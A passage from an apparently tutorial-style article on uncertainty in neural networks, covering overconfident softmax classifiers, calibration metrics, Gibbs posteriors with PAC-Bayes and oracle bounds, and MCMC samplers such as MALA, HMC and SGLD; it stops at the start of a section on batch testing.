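# Uncertainty in neural networks from MCMC sampling of a Gibbs posterior, and its use in detecting unreliable predictions

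## What could tell a network that its prediction is unreliable?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. The function depends on the network's weights, adjustable numbers that can run into the billions and are collectively written as θ. People who use a network usually also want to know how far to trust its answers, but networks are much better at producing answers than at indicating how reliable those answers are. One of the older of many proposed remedies is to replace the single network with a collection. A computer draws many settings of the weights from a probability distribution that favours settings that fit the data, using a family of random-walk methods called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Where the resulting networks disagree, the user treats the prediction as uncertain.

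In his August 2026 lecture slides, *Bayesian deep learning*, Hauberg says that a network's uncertainty estimate must be reliable even when its prediction fails, because otherwise it misleads people and does direct harm.

### Why a trained network can be confidently wrong

Training starts from n examples with known answers. A loss function ℓ puts a penalty on each output according to how far it misses the known answer, and the average penalty is the training loss, or empirical risk:

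R_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ(x_i) is the network's output for example x_i and y_i is the right answer. The training algorithm adjusts θ to make this average small. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the average is only an estimate of the expected loss over all the inputs the network might receive, which is what the user cares about. The weights with the lowest training loss therefore usually don't have the lowest expected loss.

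A classifier is a network that chooses from a fixed list of labels. Its last layer gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum: p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j). People often treat the largest probability as the network's confidence. But exponentials grow fast, so with two labels, a lead of 2 points gives the leading label a probability of 88%, and a lead of 5 points gives it more than 99%. The probabilities must also add up to one across the listed labels, so even an input that fits none of them gets a label and a probability.

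Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how misleading a network's confidence can be. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91% on random noise and 86% on digits it misread. A larger network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, averaged 80% confidence on its mistakes.

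Training itself seems to be part of the problem. Once a network labels almost every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%, and a large network has ample capacity to do this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Late in the training of a 110-layer network, test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause, and their networks are almost a decade old, but *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for particle physicists, still describes classifiers as often poorly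 calibrated and overconfident.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number α drives the softmax probability of some label towards 100%. The proof applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input. As α grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the scores and the gaps between them grow in proportion to α. The proof requires only that no two labels share the same linear part in a region, and it is hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. The theorem does not directly cover images,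 because pixel values have an upper limit and α cannot grow forever, but the MNIST result on noise suggests that this limit gives little protection against overconfidence.

### Three kinds of unreliable prediction

Networks make some bad predictions on pictures of the same sort as their training pictures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that a strong classifier of the time got wrong. It called one a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other a stone wall with 88%.

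Others come from a familiar task under changed conditions, called dataset shift. In an example from *Machine Learning*, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs from a well-lit studio, and is then used on pictures taken in dim rooms through a scratched lens. The animals are still cats and dogs, so a right answer exists and the network could in principle give it.

An input of an unknown kind belongs to none of the classes the network can predict. For a digit classifier, examples include a typeface letter and random noise. Such inputs are usually called out-of-distribution, although some writers also use the term for shifted inputs.

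These cases need separate tests because a method can do well on one and badly on another. Temperature scaling, a popular fix for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a single number tuned on held-out examples. (This temperature is unrelated to the temperature of a Gibbs posterior, the distribution from which MCMC draws the weights.) Guo and colleagues found the fix surprisingly effective, assuming that the held-out and test examples come from the same source. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested digit classifiers on digits that were rotated or moved sideways. Temperature scaling still gave good probabilities on ordinary test digits, but on the altered digits every other method they tried did better, except the network with no fix. When they gave the classifiers letters instead of digits, most of the methods produced high confidence.

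The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to mark parts of speech in newspaper text and then gave it weblogs. Its average confidence on the weblogs was 93%, and its confidence hardly helped to distinguish blog words from newspaper words. They note that the weblogs are unusually similar to the training text. Whether a detector should have flagged them probably depends on whether the network still tagged them correctly.

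### Noise in the world and gaps in the data

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because whoever makes the prediction lacks information (epistemic uncertainty). More information can remove only epistemic uncertainty. To use Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, nobody can say how a fair coin will land, however many tosses they have watched. A person who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but can look it up in a dictionary.

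In a neural network, the missing knowledge is mostly about the weights, which the training data did not fully determine. Softmax probabilities do not separate the two sources of uncertainty. A value of 50% may mean that the picture is ambiguous or that the training data contained nothing like it. The distinction matters to a user who can, for instance, collect more data or pass the case to a person, but it may not matter to someone who must act on the prediction at once.

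Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what is held fixed. If two classes overlap on one measurement, more examples will not separate them, but adding a second measurement may separate them completely. *Machine Learning* warns that the terminology can mislead particle physicists, because writers on machine learning often pair "aleatoric" with "statistical", while in physics statistical error shrinks as an experiment collects more data, which makes it reducible.

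Researchers also dispute whether the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is adequate for the ways people use it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the literature uses each term for several different quantities and then treats them as one. They start instead from the decision that the prediction informs, and consider how far its expected loss would fall with more data. *Position* (2025), a critique focused on language-model agents, finds that the same simple case can be maximally uncertain under one definition of epistemic uncertainty and minimally uncertain under another. Disagreement between plausible models is one of those definitions, and the one that sampling lets us measure. Its usefulness is best judged by whether it identifies bad predictions in practice.

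### Many networks in place of one

The idea behind sampling is that a training set rarely determines a single setting of the weights. Many settings fit it about equally well but may give different predictions on new inputs. Suppose that twenty networks all classify the training digits correctly, but eleven classify a new, smudged digit as a 3 and nine as an 8. Their disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the answer, yet any one of them, used alone, might have given its prediction with 95% confidence.

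The same reasoning applies to the theorem about ReLU networks. Far from the data, each network's confidence in some label approaches 100%, but the theorem doesn't imply that two networks will predict the same label. If they predict different labels, averaging their predictions gives low confidence even though each network's confidence is high. If they agree, the average is as overconfident as the individual networks, so agreement is weaker evidence of a reliable prediction than disagreement is of an unreliable one.

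Bayesian statistics gives a rule for choosing which networks to use. It starts with a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. A common prior is a bell curve around zero, which favours small weights. The likelihood measures how well a set of weights fits the data. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, which concentrates on weights that the prior allows and the data support. A Gibbs posterior replaces the likelihood with a function of the training loss.

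Hauberg describes the step from ordinary training to the Bayesian approach as giving up on a best set of parameters. The Bayesian prediction is an average over all possible settings of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly, except for very small networks. Monte Carlo averaging approximates it by drawing a manageable number of settings from the posterior, running the input through each of the resulting networks, and averaging the outputs. Calculating the spread of the outputs around the average then takes little extra computation.

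The approach is about as old as the modern study of neural networks. In 1992 David MacKay approximated the posterior by a bell curve centred on the best weights found in training. In 1995 Radford Neal, in his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, sampled the weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo instead. In *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC*, a tutorial for programmers, Chandra and Simmons (2023) attribute the slow progress since then largely to network size, because each weight adds a dimension for the chain to explore.

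A second difficulty is that a prior over the weights of a deep network is hard to justify, because, according to *Machine Learning*, people have almost no insight into what the individual weights do. The resulting predictions may still be good, but that has to be measured.

### How to score an uncertainty estimate

Calibration asks whether stated probabilities match frequencies. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure the mismatch, one sorts the n test predictions into bins B_m by confidence and compares the share of correct answers in each bin, acc(B_m), with the average confidence there, conf(B_m). The expected calibration error is the weighted average gap:

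ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The ideal expected calibration error is zero, but a useless forecaster can achieve it. Ovadia and colleagues note that a forecaster that ignores the input and always predicts the overall frequency of each label is perfectly calibrated. The error also varies with the choice of bins.

Log-likelihood doesn't have this loophole, because only the true probabilities achieve the best score on average. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the correct answers. Most papers flip the sign and report the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. A correct answer adds 0.01 to the total if the network gave it a probability of 99%, 0.69 if 50%, and 6.9 if 0.1%. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the total. Ovadia and colleagues count this as a drawback, but it may be an advantage for someone worried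 about confident mistakes.

Both scores need a right answer, so neither applies to an input of an unknown kind. The third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of hits against false alarms), needs only a bad group and a good group, such as wrong and right answers, or unfamiliar and familiar inputs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. Random uncertainty scores give 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a network can be badly overconfident and still have an excellent AUROC.

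Ordinary networks behave roughly this way. Hendrycks and Gimpel scored each prediction by its softmax probability alone, and the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. Results are similar for unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published results, including three in which a CIFAR-10 classifier was given photographs of house numbers and softmax confidence alone scored between 89.9% and 91.8%. A collection of sampled networks has to improve on figures like these to justify the extra computation.

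A high AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is when the cases it should catch are rare. The MNIST network misclassified 169 of 10,000 test digits. A detector that flagged all 169 errors and 5% of the correct predictions would raise about 490 false alarms, nearly three for every real error.

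## What is a Gibbs posterior?

A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over a network's weights that favours weights with a low training loss. It combines the training loss R_n(θ) with the density π(θ) of the prior:

π_λ(θ) = exp(−λ R_n(θ)) π(θ) / Z

Z is the integral of exp(−λ R_n(θ)) π(θ) over all possible weights, and dividing by it makes the total probability equal to one. The positive number λ, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the distribution favours weights with a low loss. The vocabulary comes from statistical physics, where the same formula with energy in place of training loss gives the probability of each state of a system at a fixed temperature.

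Suppose two weight settings have equal prior density and training losses of 0.0100 and 0.0105. With λ = 1,000, the setting with the lower loss has e^0.5, or about 1.6, times the posterior density of the other. With λ = 10,000, the ratio is e^5, or about 148. As λ approaches zero, the posterior approaches the prior, and as λ grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss.

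The probability of a group of settings, however, depends on how much of the prior the group fills as well as on its density. If settings with a loss near 0.0105 fill a thousand times as much of the prior as settings with a loss near 0.0100, then even at λ = 10,000 a random draw is almost seven times as likely to come from the worse group. Sampling a Gibbs posterior is therefore different from searching for the best-fitting network.

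Gibbs sampling is an MCMC algorithm that updates one variable at a time, drawing each new value from that variable's distribution given the current values of all the others. It is different from a Gibbs posterior, although both are named after the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. Gibbs sampling can be used on many distributions that don't involve a training loss. For neural networks people mostly use other algorithms, because the distribution of one weight given all the rest is rarely easy to draw from.

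### Where the formula comes from

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it is the exact solution to a minimisation problem. Ordinary training looks for the best single setting of the weights. Suppose that we look instead for the best distribution ν over weights, meaning the one with the smallest value of

J(ν) = ∫ R_n(θ) ν(θ) dθ + (1/λ) KL(ν‖π)

The first term is the average training loss of networks drawn from ν. On its own, it would be smallest if ν put all its probability on the weights with the lowest training loss. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and 1/λ sets its price. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

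KL(ν‖π) = ∫ ν(θ) log( ν(θ) / π(θ) ) dθ

which is never negative and is zero only when ν equals π. If ν keeps a fraction q of the prior's probability and discards the rest, the divergence is log(1/q). So with a prior that is uniform over a box, halving the range of one weight costs log 2, about 0.69, and halving the range of all Q weights costs Q log 2. Pinning the weights to a single exact setting costs infinitely much, which is why the solution is always spread out.

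To solve the problem, take logarithms in the definition of the Gibbs posterior, which gives log π_λ(θ) = log π(θ) − λ R_n(θ) − log Z. Putting this into the divergence between ν and π_λ gives

KL(ν‖π_λ) = KL(ν‖π) + λ ∫ R_n(θ) ν(θ) dθ + log Z = λ J(ν) + log Z

Z does not depend on ν, so any ν that minimises J also minimises the divergence on the left. That divergence is zero when ν is the Gibbs posterior and positive for every other distribution, so the Gibbs posterior is the only minimiser. *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2023), a study of sampling for neural networks, defines the Gibbs posterior by this minimisation and derives the exponential from it. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) credits the result to Kullback for a finite set of settings and to Donsker and Varadhan for the general case.

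### When it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior

The ordinary posterior has the likelihood where the Gibbs posterior has exp(−λ R_n(θ)), so the two are identical whenever these are proportional. Take a network that predicts a number, with squared loss, and suppose that each outcome is the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The likelihood of the n training outcomes is then proportional to

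exp( −Σ (y_i − f_θ(x_i))² / (2σ²) ) = exp( −(n / 2σ²) R_n(θ) )

This matches the Gibbs posterior if λ = n/(2σ²), or equivalently if the noise variance σ² is n/(2λ). Each λ therefore gives the correct Bayesian posterior for a particular noise level, and only one λ corresponds to the actual noise level of the data.

The chosen λ can be far from the Bayesian value. Bieringer and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 simulated points whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a Bayesian λ of 12.5 million. They used λ = 10,000 for the standard version of the sampler, which would be the Bayesian value if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.71.

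For a classifier, the usual training loss is the average negative log-likelihood. With this loss, exp(−λ R_n(θ)) is the likelihood raised to the power λ/n, so λ = n gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Statisticians call the posterior tempered or fractional when the power is below one, and machine-learning researchers call it cold when the power is above one.

### An example with one unknown number

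Suppose that someone measures an unknown quantity θ 100 times, each time with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and has a flat prior, which treats all values alike. The "network" is now a single adjustable number. With squared loss,

R_n(θ) = (θ − ȳ)² + a constant

where ȳ is the average of the measurements. The Gibbs posterior is proportional to exp(−λ(θ − ȳ)²), which is a normal distribution centred on ȳ with variance 1/(2λ).

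| λ | Standard deviation | Central 95% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | ȳ ± 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.10 | ȳ ± 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.03 | ȳ ± 0.06 |

Only λ = 50 gives the Bayesian posterior, since n/(2σ²) = 100/2. Its standard deviation also matches the standard deviation ȳ would have if the experimenter repeated all 100 measurements many times, which is 1/√100 = 0.10. With λ = 500, the 95% interval would contain the true value in fewer than half of such repetitions. The centre is the same in every row, so a test of prediction accuracy could not distinguish the three posteriors.

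The variance 1/(2λ) doesn't depend on the number of measurements or the noise level, so the user has to account for both when choosing λ. If the noise variance were 4 instead of 1, the standard deviation of ȳ would be 0.20, but the posterior with λ = 50 would still have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the experimenter took 10,000 measurements and left λ at 50, the posterior would not get narrower.

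### Learning from a loss without a noise model

The noise in the example was known, but in real data its size may vary with the input, and a few outcomes may be outliers. Wang and Yang (2026) warn in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* that ordinary Bayesian inference with a wrong model can give wrong estimates and understate the uncertainty. Instead of a noise model, a Gibbs posterior uses a loss that measures the errors the user cares about. Minimizing expected squared loss gives the mean outcome, and minimizing expected absolute loss gives the median, whatever the shape of the noise.

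Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, argue that the Gibbs posterior is a legitimate way to update beliefs. One of their requirements is coherence, which means that updating on the first half of the data, and then using the result as the prior for the second half, should give the same beliefs as updating on all the data at once. The exponential form meets this requirement because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Each example multiplies the density by exp(−(λ/n) ℓ), where ℓ is its loss, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter as long as the weight per example, λ/n, stays fixed.

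With squared loss, the Gibbs posterior is exactly the posterior of a Gaussian model, whether or not the user believes in that model, so a single outlier shifts it just as far. Dropping the noise model therefore does not make the posterior robust. Any gain in robustness has to come from a better loss or a better λ.

Without a likelihood, the loss alone does not determine how much each example should count. So λ has to be set some other way, and the width of the posterior, which is supposed to measure the uncertainty, depends on it. For example, if the measurements change from metres to centimetres, the squared loss grows 10,000-fold, and the same λ gives a far narrower posterior. In a Gaussian likelihood, σ² changes with the units and cancels this effect.

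The probabilities also lose their usual meaning when exp(−λ R_n(θ)) is not a likelihood. Under a correct model and prior, a posterior probability of 95% is the probability of a statement given the data. Without a likelihood, a region with 95% of the posterior is a set of weights with low loss, and the user has to check separately how often such regions contain the truth. Such a loss also doesn't describe how individual outcomes scatter around a prediction. Disagreement between sampled networks can still reflect epistemic uncertainty, but the user has to estimate aleatoric uncertainty by other means.

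### A guarantee that needs no noise model

There is another justification for the Gibbs posterior, which has nothing to do with beliefs. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") puts upper limits on the loss to expect on new data. Alquier's tutorial starts from a bound by the French statistician Olivier Catoni. Write R(θ) for the expected loss on a new example, and suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and C. Then, for any λ fixed in advance, with a probability of at least 1 − ε over the choice of the training set, every distribution ν over weights satisfies

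∫ R(θ) ν(θ) dθ ≤ ∫ R_n(θ) ν(θ) dθ + λC²/(8n) + ( KL(ν‖π) + log(1/ε) ) / λ

On the right-hand side, only the average training loss and KL(ν‖π)/λ depend on ν, and their sum is J(ν). The Gibbs posterior minimizes J, so it has the lowest bound of any distribution. The penalty in J allows for ν having been chosen after looking at the data.

The proof begins with one weight setting, fixed before the data arrive. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, limits how far its training loss can fall below its expected loss by chance. Catoni averages this limit over the prior, then uses the same identity that produced the Gibbs posterior to extend it to all other distributions. The resulting bound includes a term for each distribution's divergence from the prior.

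The bound is easy to evaluate for a finite number of networks. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate networks, a uniform prior, 10,000 training examples and ε = 0.05, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The bound is then tightest when λ is about 890. With a probability of 95%, the average error rate of networks drawn from the Gibbs posterior is at most 2.2 percentage points above the lowest training error among the 1,000. With a million candidates, this margin would be only 2.9 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

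The bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't cover shifts such as a dark photograph or an unknown kind of object. Alquier says that a lot of work remains to be done on such shifts. The bound also limits only the average loss, so it doesn't show that the spread of the sampled networks is right.

Real networks have a continuum of possible weights, so the divergence replaces the logarithm, and it can be very large. Alquier credits Dziugaite and Roy with the first informative bounds for deep networks, in 2017. Their upper bounds on the error rate for the MNIST digits ranged from 16% to 22%, while the true rate was about 3%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later lowered the bound to 2.79%, for networks with a test error of 2%. Both groups restricted ν to Gaussian distributions and tuned the prior, so their figures do not apply to a Gibbs posterior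 sampled by MCMC.

### How close a sample comes to the best network

Catoni's bound can be computed from the training data, but an oracle inequality cannot, because it compares the method with the best weights one could choose if the true data distribution were known. It shows how much the method loses by learning from a finite sample.

Bieringer and colleagues prove an oracle inequality for networks that predict a number. They measure a network by its excess risk E(θ), the mean squared difference between its output and the true function f. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest excess risk, L the number of hidden layers and r the number of units in each. The prior is uniform, with every weight between −B and B. If λ = n/K₀ and n is large enough, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ one random draw θ from the posterior satisfies

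E(θ) ≤ 12 E(θ*) + (K₁/n) ( Q L log(rBn) + log(2/δ) )

K₀ and K₁ depend only on the size of the true function and on the noise. The noise need not be Gaussian, but it must rarely take extreme values. The theorem applies to a variant of the Gibbs posterior that takes less computation to sample, and the ordinary Gibbs posterior is a special case of this variant.

The same inequality holds for the posterior mean prediction, the average output of all the networks in the posterior, with a different constant in place of K₁. This is to be expected for squared loss, because the average excess risk of the individual networks equals the excess risk of their mean prediction plus their average squared distance from that mean, which measures how much they disagree. The excess risk of the mean prediction is therefore never larger than the average excess risk of the networks.

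The first term on the right is needed because even the best network of a given shape may not match the true function. Its factor of 12 is large. If the best network has an excess risk of 0.01, this term alone is 0.12. Steffen and Trabs (2022), in *A PAC-Bayes oracle inequality for sparse neural networks*, had already proved a version with a factor of 4. They can bring that factor as close to 1 as they like by accepting a larger constant in the second term. Their prior favours networks with many zero weights, and their second term counts only the nonzero weights.

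The second term is the penalty for learning and comes from the divergence. The proof compares the posterior with a uniform distribution on a tiny region around θ*, where each weight has a range of order 1/n. Narrowing one weight that far adds about log n to the divergence, so narrowing Q weights adds about Q log n. Dividing by λ, which is proportional to n, leaves Q log(n)/n.

This term is small only if the network has far fewer weights than training examples. If the function being learned has one input and is not too jagged, the recommended network under the theory has one hidden layer whose width grows like the cube root of n. With n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, that means 22 units and 67 weights, and Q log(n)/n is 0.06. Bieringer and colleagues show that networks whose size grows this way learn about as fast as any method can.

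The bound is too large to be useful for the paper's own simulation, however. The network there has two hidden layers of 100 units and 10,401 weights, again with 10,000 training points. Q log(n)/n is now 9.6, before including the factor for depth and K₁, which is above 3,000 according to the formulas in the proof. By comparison, the true function stays between 0 and 0.8 on the training range, and a network that always predicted zero would have an excess risk of about 0.15. Even if all the constants were 1, reducing the second term to 0.01 would take about 17 million training points.

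The sampled networks did far better than that. In the runs that used all the training data to accept or reject each step, the mean squared distance between the posterior mean and the true function stayed below a threshold that averaged 0.0014 or less. The chains started from trained weights and may not have moved far from them, so this result does not show that the theorem merely overestimates the posterior's error. The theorem also does not strictly apply to these runs, because they used a λ of 10,000, while the paper's explicit choice of λ works out at about 50 here.

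### Counting directions instead of weights

A bound that grows with the number of weights will be too loose to be useful for large networks. There is reason to think it is looser than necessary, because many different weight settings compute the same function. For instance, doubling all the weights going into a ReLU unit, along with its bias, and halving the weights going out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The data cannot determine this scaling, but the predictions don't depend on it.

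Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures complexity in a way that allows for this. As a small number t shrinks, the share of the prior's probability on weights with an excess risk below t falls roughly like t^κ, where the exponent κ is called the real log canonical threshold. If each of the d weights matters separately, κ = d/2. Otherwise it can be much lower. For example, if a toy network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero, the excess risk is proportional to a²b². The risk is small if either weight is close enough to zero, and κ is 1/2 instead of 1.

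Wang and Yang use this exponent to bound the average excess risk of a Gibbs posterior. With λ = ωn, for a small enough constant ω, their bound is

[ 2 / ((1 − ωV/2) ω n) ] · ( κ log n + log(2/δ) + a constant )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where V depends on the noise and on the largest output that the networks can give. (They also subtract a smaller term that grows even more slowly than log n.) For ReLU networks, they combine the bound with an earlier result: if the true function is itself a ReLU network, κ is at most half the number of weights in the smallest network that computes it. The size of the network that the user actually trains drops out of the leading term.

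This addresses the weakness of the older bound, but the new bound is still too large to be useful at this scale. Suppose that a network with 100 weights could compute the true function, that all outputs lie between −1 and 1, and that there is almost no noise. V is then 32, and the best choice of ω makes the factor in front 128/n. For 10,000 training points, the leading term is 5.9. It would be 613 if κ were half of 10,401, so the improvement is about a hundredfold. But the mean squared difference between two functions with values between −1 and 1 is at most 4, so a bound of 5.9 doesn't rule out any such function. Reducing the leading term to 0.1 would take almost 900,000 training points.

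The theorem also doesn't cover the simulation by Bieringer and colleagues, because the true function there is part parabola and part sine wave. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so it can only approximate that curve.

The additive constant does not depend on n, but it may depend on the size of the trained network. Wang and Yang also apply their theory to filling in a partly observed table of numbers by writing it as the product of two smaller tables. In that case, their upper bound on the constant grows faster than the number of adjustable parameters. They give no bound on the constant for ReLU networks, so the penalty for surplus weights may simply have moved there.

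## How does a Markov chain draw network weights from it?

We can't compute the constant Z in the Gibbs posterior for a network with thousands of weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this problem by using the ratio of the posterior densities of two weight settings. Z cancels in this ratio, which depends only on the settings' training losses and prior densities. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the previous one, and here a state is a complete setting of the weights. With the right rule for moving between states, the share of time the chain spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability.

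### One step of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm

The simplest chains propose a random change to the weights. In a large network almost every random change of any size makes the loss worse, so these chains have to creep. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) makes better proposals by using the gradient ∇R_n(θ), the vector that points in the direction in which the training loss rises fastest. From the current weights θ, it proposes

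θ' = θ − γ ∇R_n(θ) + s W

where γ is the step size, s is the noise level and W is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Without the last term this is gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. The noise keeps the chain from settling at the lowest loss it can find.

The chain then decides whether to move, using the Metropolis-Hastings test. It accepts the proposal with probability

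α = min( 1, [π_λ(θ') / π_λ(θ)] · [q(θ | θ') / q(θ' | θ)] )

The first ratio is larger for proposals with a higher posterior density. With a uniform prior on a box, it equals exp(λR_n(θ) − λR_n(θ')) for proposals inside the box and zero outside it. The second ratio compares two proposal densities. The forward density q(θ' | θ) measures how likely the chain was to propose θ' from θ, and it is proportional to exp(−|θ' − θ + γ∇R_n(θ)|² / (2s²)). The backward density q(θ | θ') measures how likely the chain would be to propose θ from θ', using the gradient at θ'. If the chain rejects the proposal, it keeps its current weights for another step, and they count again in any average.

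In a toy network with one weight, a flat prior and the training loss R(θ) = (θ − 1)², setting λ = 2, γ = 0.1 and s = 0.5 makes the Gibbs posterior a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If the chain is at 0, the gradient is −2 and proposals are centred on 0.2. If it draws 0.5, the loss falls from 1 to 0.25, so the posterior density rises by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. This forward move needs a noise of 0.3. At 0.5 the gradient is −1, so proposals would be centred on 0.6 and a return to 0 would need a noise of −0.6. The backward proposal density is therefore e^−0.54, or about 0.58, times the forward density. The product of the two ratios is about 2.6, and the chain accepts the proposal because this is above 1.

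A chain at 0.5 that happened to propose 0 would face the inverse ratio, and would accept with a probability of about 0.38.

### Why the test leaves the posterior unchanged

Suppose a huge number of these chains run side by side, already distributed according to the posterior. The flow of chains from 0 to 0.5 is proportional to the posterior density at 0, times the density of proposing the move, times the probability of accepting it. Leaving out constants that are the same in both directions, this is 0.135 × 0.835 × 1 = 0.113. The flow from 0.5 to 0 is 0.607 × 0.487 × 0.383, which is also 0.113. The acceptance rule makes the two flows equal for every pair of settings, a property called detailed balance. No region gains or loses chains overall, so the chains stay distributed according to the posterior.

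To reach the posterior from somewhere else, a chain must also be ergodic, as Chandra and Simmons explain. This roughly means that it keeps returning to every region and does not do so in a fixed cycle. The posterior is then the only distribution that the chain leaves unchanged. For MALA, Bieringer and colleagues cite a 1996 theorem by Roberts and Tweedie that gives convergence at a geometric rate, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The factor can be so close to 1 that the theorem does not help decide how long to run a chain.

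The test lets the user choose γ and s freely without changing the target. If the chain in the example accepted every proposal, it would settle into a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.83 instead of 0.5. But a poor choice makes the chain slow. If s is too large, most proposals land on weights with a high loss. If s is much smaller than the gradient step, the chain is very unlikely to propose the reverse of a move. For instance, when the gradient step is three times as long as s and the gradient is about the same at both ends, the backward density for a median draw is e^18 (about 66 million) times smaller than the forward density, so the chain rejects almost every proposal unless the loss falls enormously.

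Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which physicists introduced in 1987, makes longer moves. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is λR_n(θ) − log π(θ). It gives the ball a random momentum p and simulates its frictionless motion in many small steps, each of which needs a new gradient. The total energy H is the height plus |p|²/2. Exact motion would conserve H, so the chain could accept every end point. Because the simulation is slightly inaccurate, the chain accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), then discards the momentum. The ball travels in a consistent direction, so successive samples resemble each other less than in a random walk.

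### Dropping the test to save computation

Each step of MALA requires the loss and its gradient at the proposed weights, computed on all n training examples. The chain already has both for the current weights. Ordinary training uses a small random batch for each step. With a million examples and batches of 500, one step on the full data takes about as much computation as 2,000 steps on batches, and HMC requires many full gradients for a single move.

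In 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which uses batches and leaves out the acceptance test. With a flat prior, the update is

θ ← θ − γ g(θ) + √(2γ/λ) W

where g(θ) is the gradient of the average loss on the batch. The noise level is no longer a free choice. The update approximates a random motion in continuous time, the Langevin diffusion, which has the Gibbs posterior as its long-run distribution only if the noise has this size. MALA can use the wrong noise because its test makes up for it, but SGLD has no test.

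A computer has to take steps of finite length, so the approximation is never exact. In the one-weight example with exact gradients, the long-run variance is 1/(2λ(1 − γ)) instead of 1/(2λ). The standard deviation is 0.53 with γ = 0.1 and 0.503 with γ = 0.01, while the true value is 0.5. Batches add a second error because the batch gradient is noisy. If its noise has a standard deviation of 2, the chain's standard deviation is 0.62 with the larger step and 0.51 with the smaller one. A smaller step reduces this error because the batch noise adds a variance proportional to γ² at each step, while the deliberate noise adds a variance proportional to γ.

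Welling and Teh therefore let the step size γ fall towards zero, slowly enough that the chain could still travel any distance. Averages along the chain then converge to the right values, but even under the best schedule, halving the error takes about eight times as many steps, compared with four times for ordinary Monte Carlo. In practice, people usually keep the step size fixed and accept some bias. Larger datasets need a smaller step if λ grows in proportion to n and the batch size stays the same, because the deliberate noise shrinks while the batch noise does not, and the batch noise would otherwise dominate.

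HMC also has a batch version, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which Chen, Fox and Guestrin published in 2014. If one simply puts batch gradients into HMC, their noise keeps kicking the ball, which gains energy and climbs to weights with a higher loss. SGHMC adds friction to drain that energy:

p ← (1 − a) p − γ g(θ) + √(2aγ/λ) W,  θ ← θ + p

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the friction, and a user with an estimate of the batch noise can reduce the added noise accordingly. Friction also damps the momentum that made HMC attractive. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that people usually run stochastic HMC and Langevin samplers with very heavy friction, which probably makes the samplers less efficient.

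### Testing on a random batch

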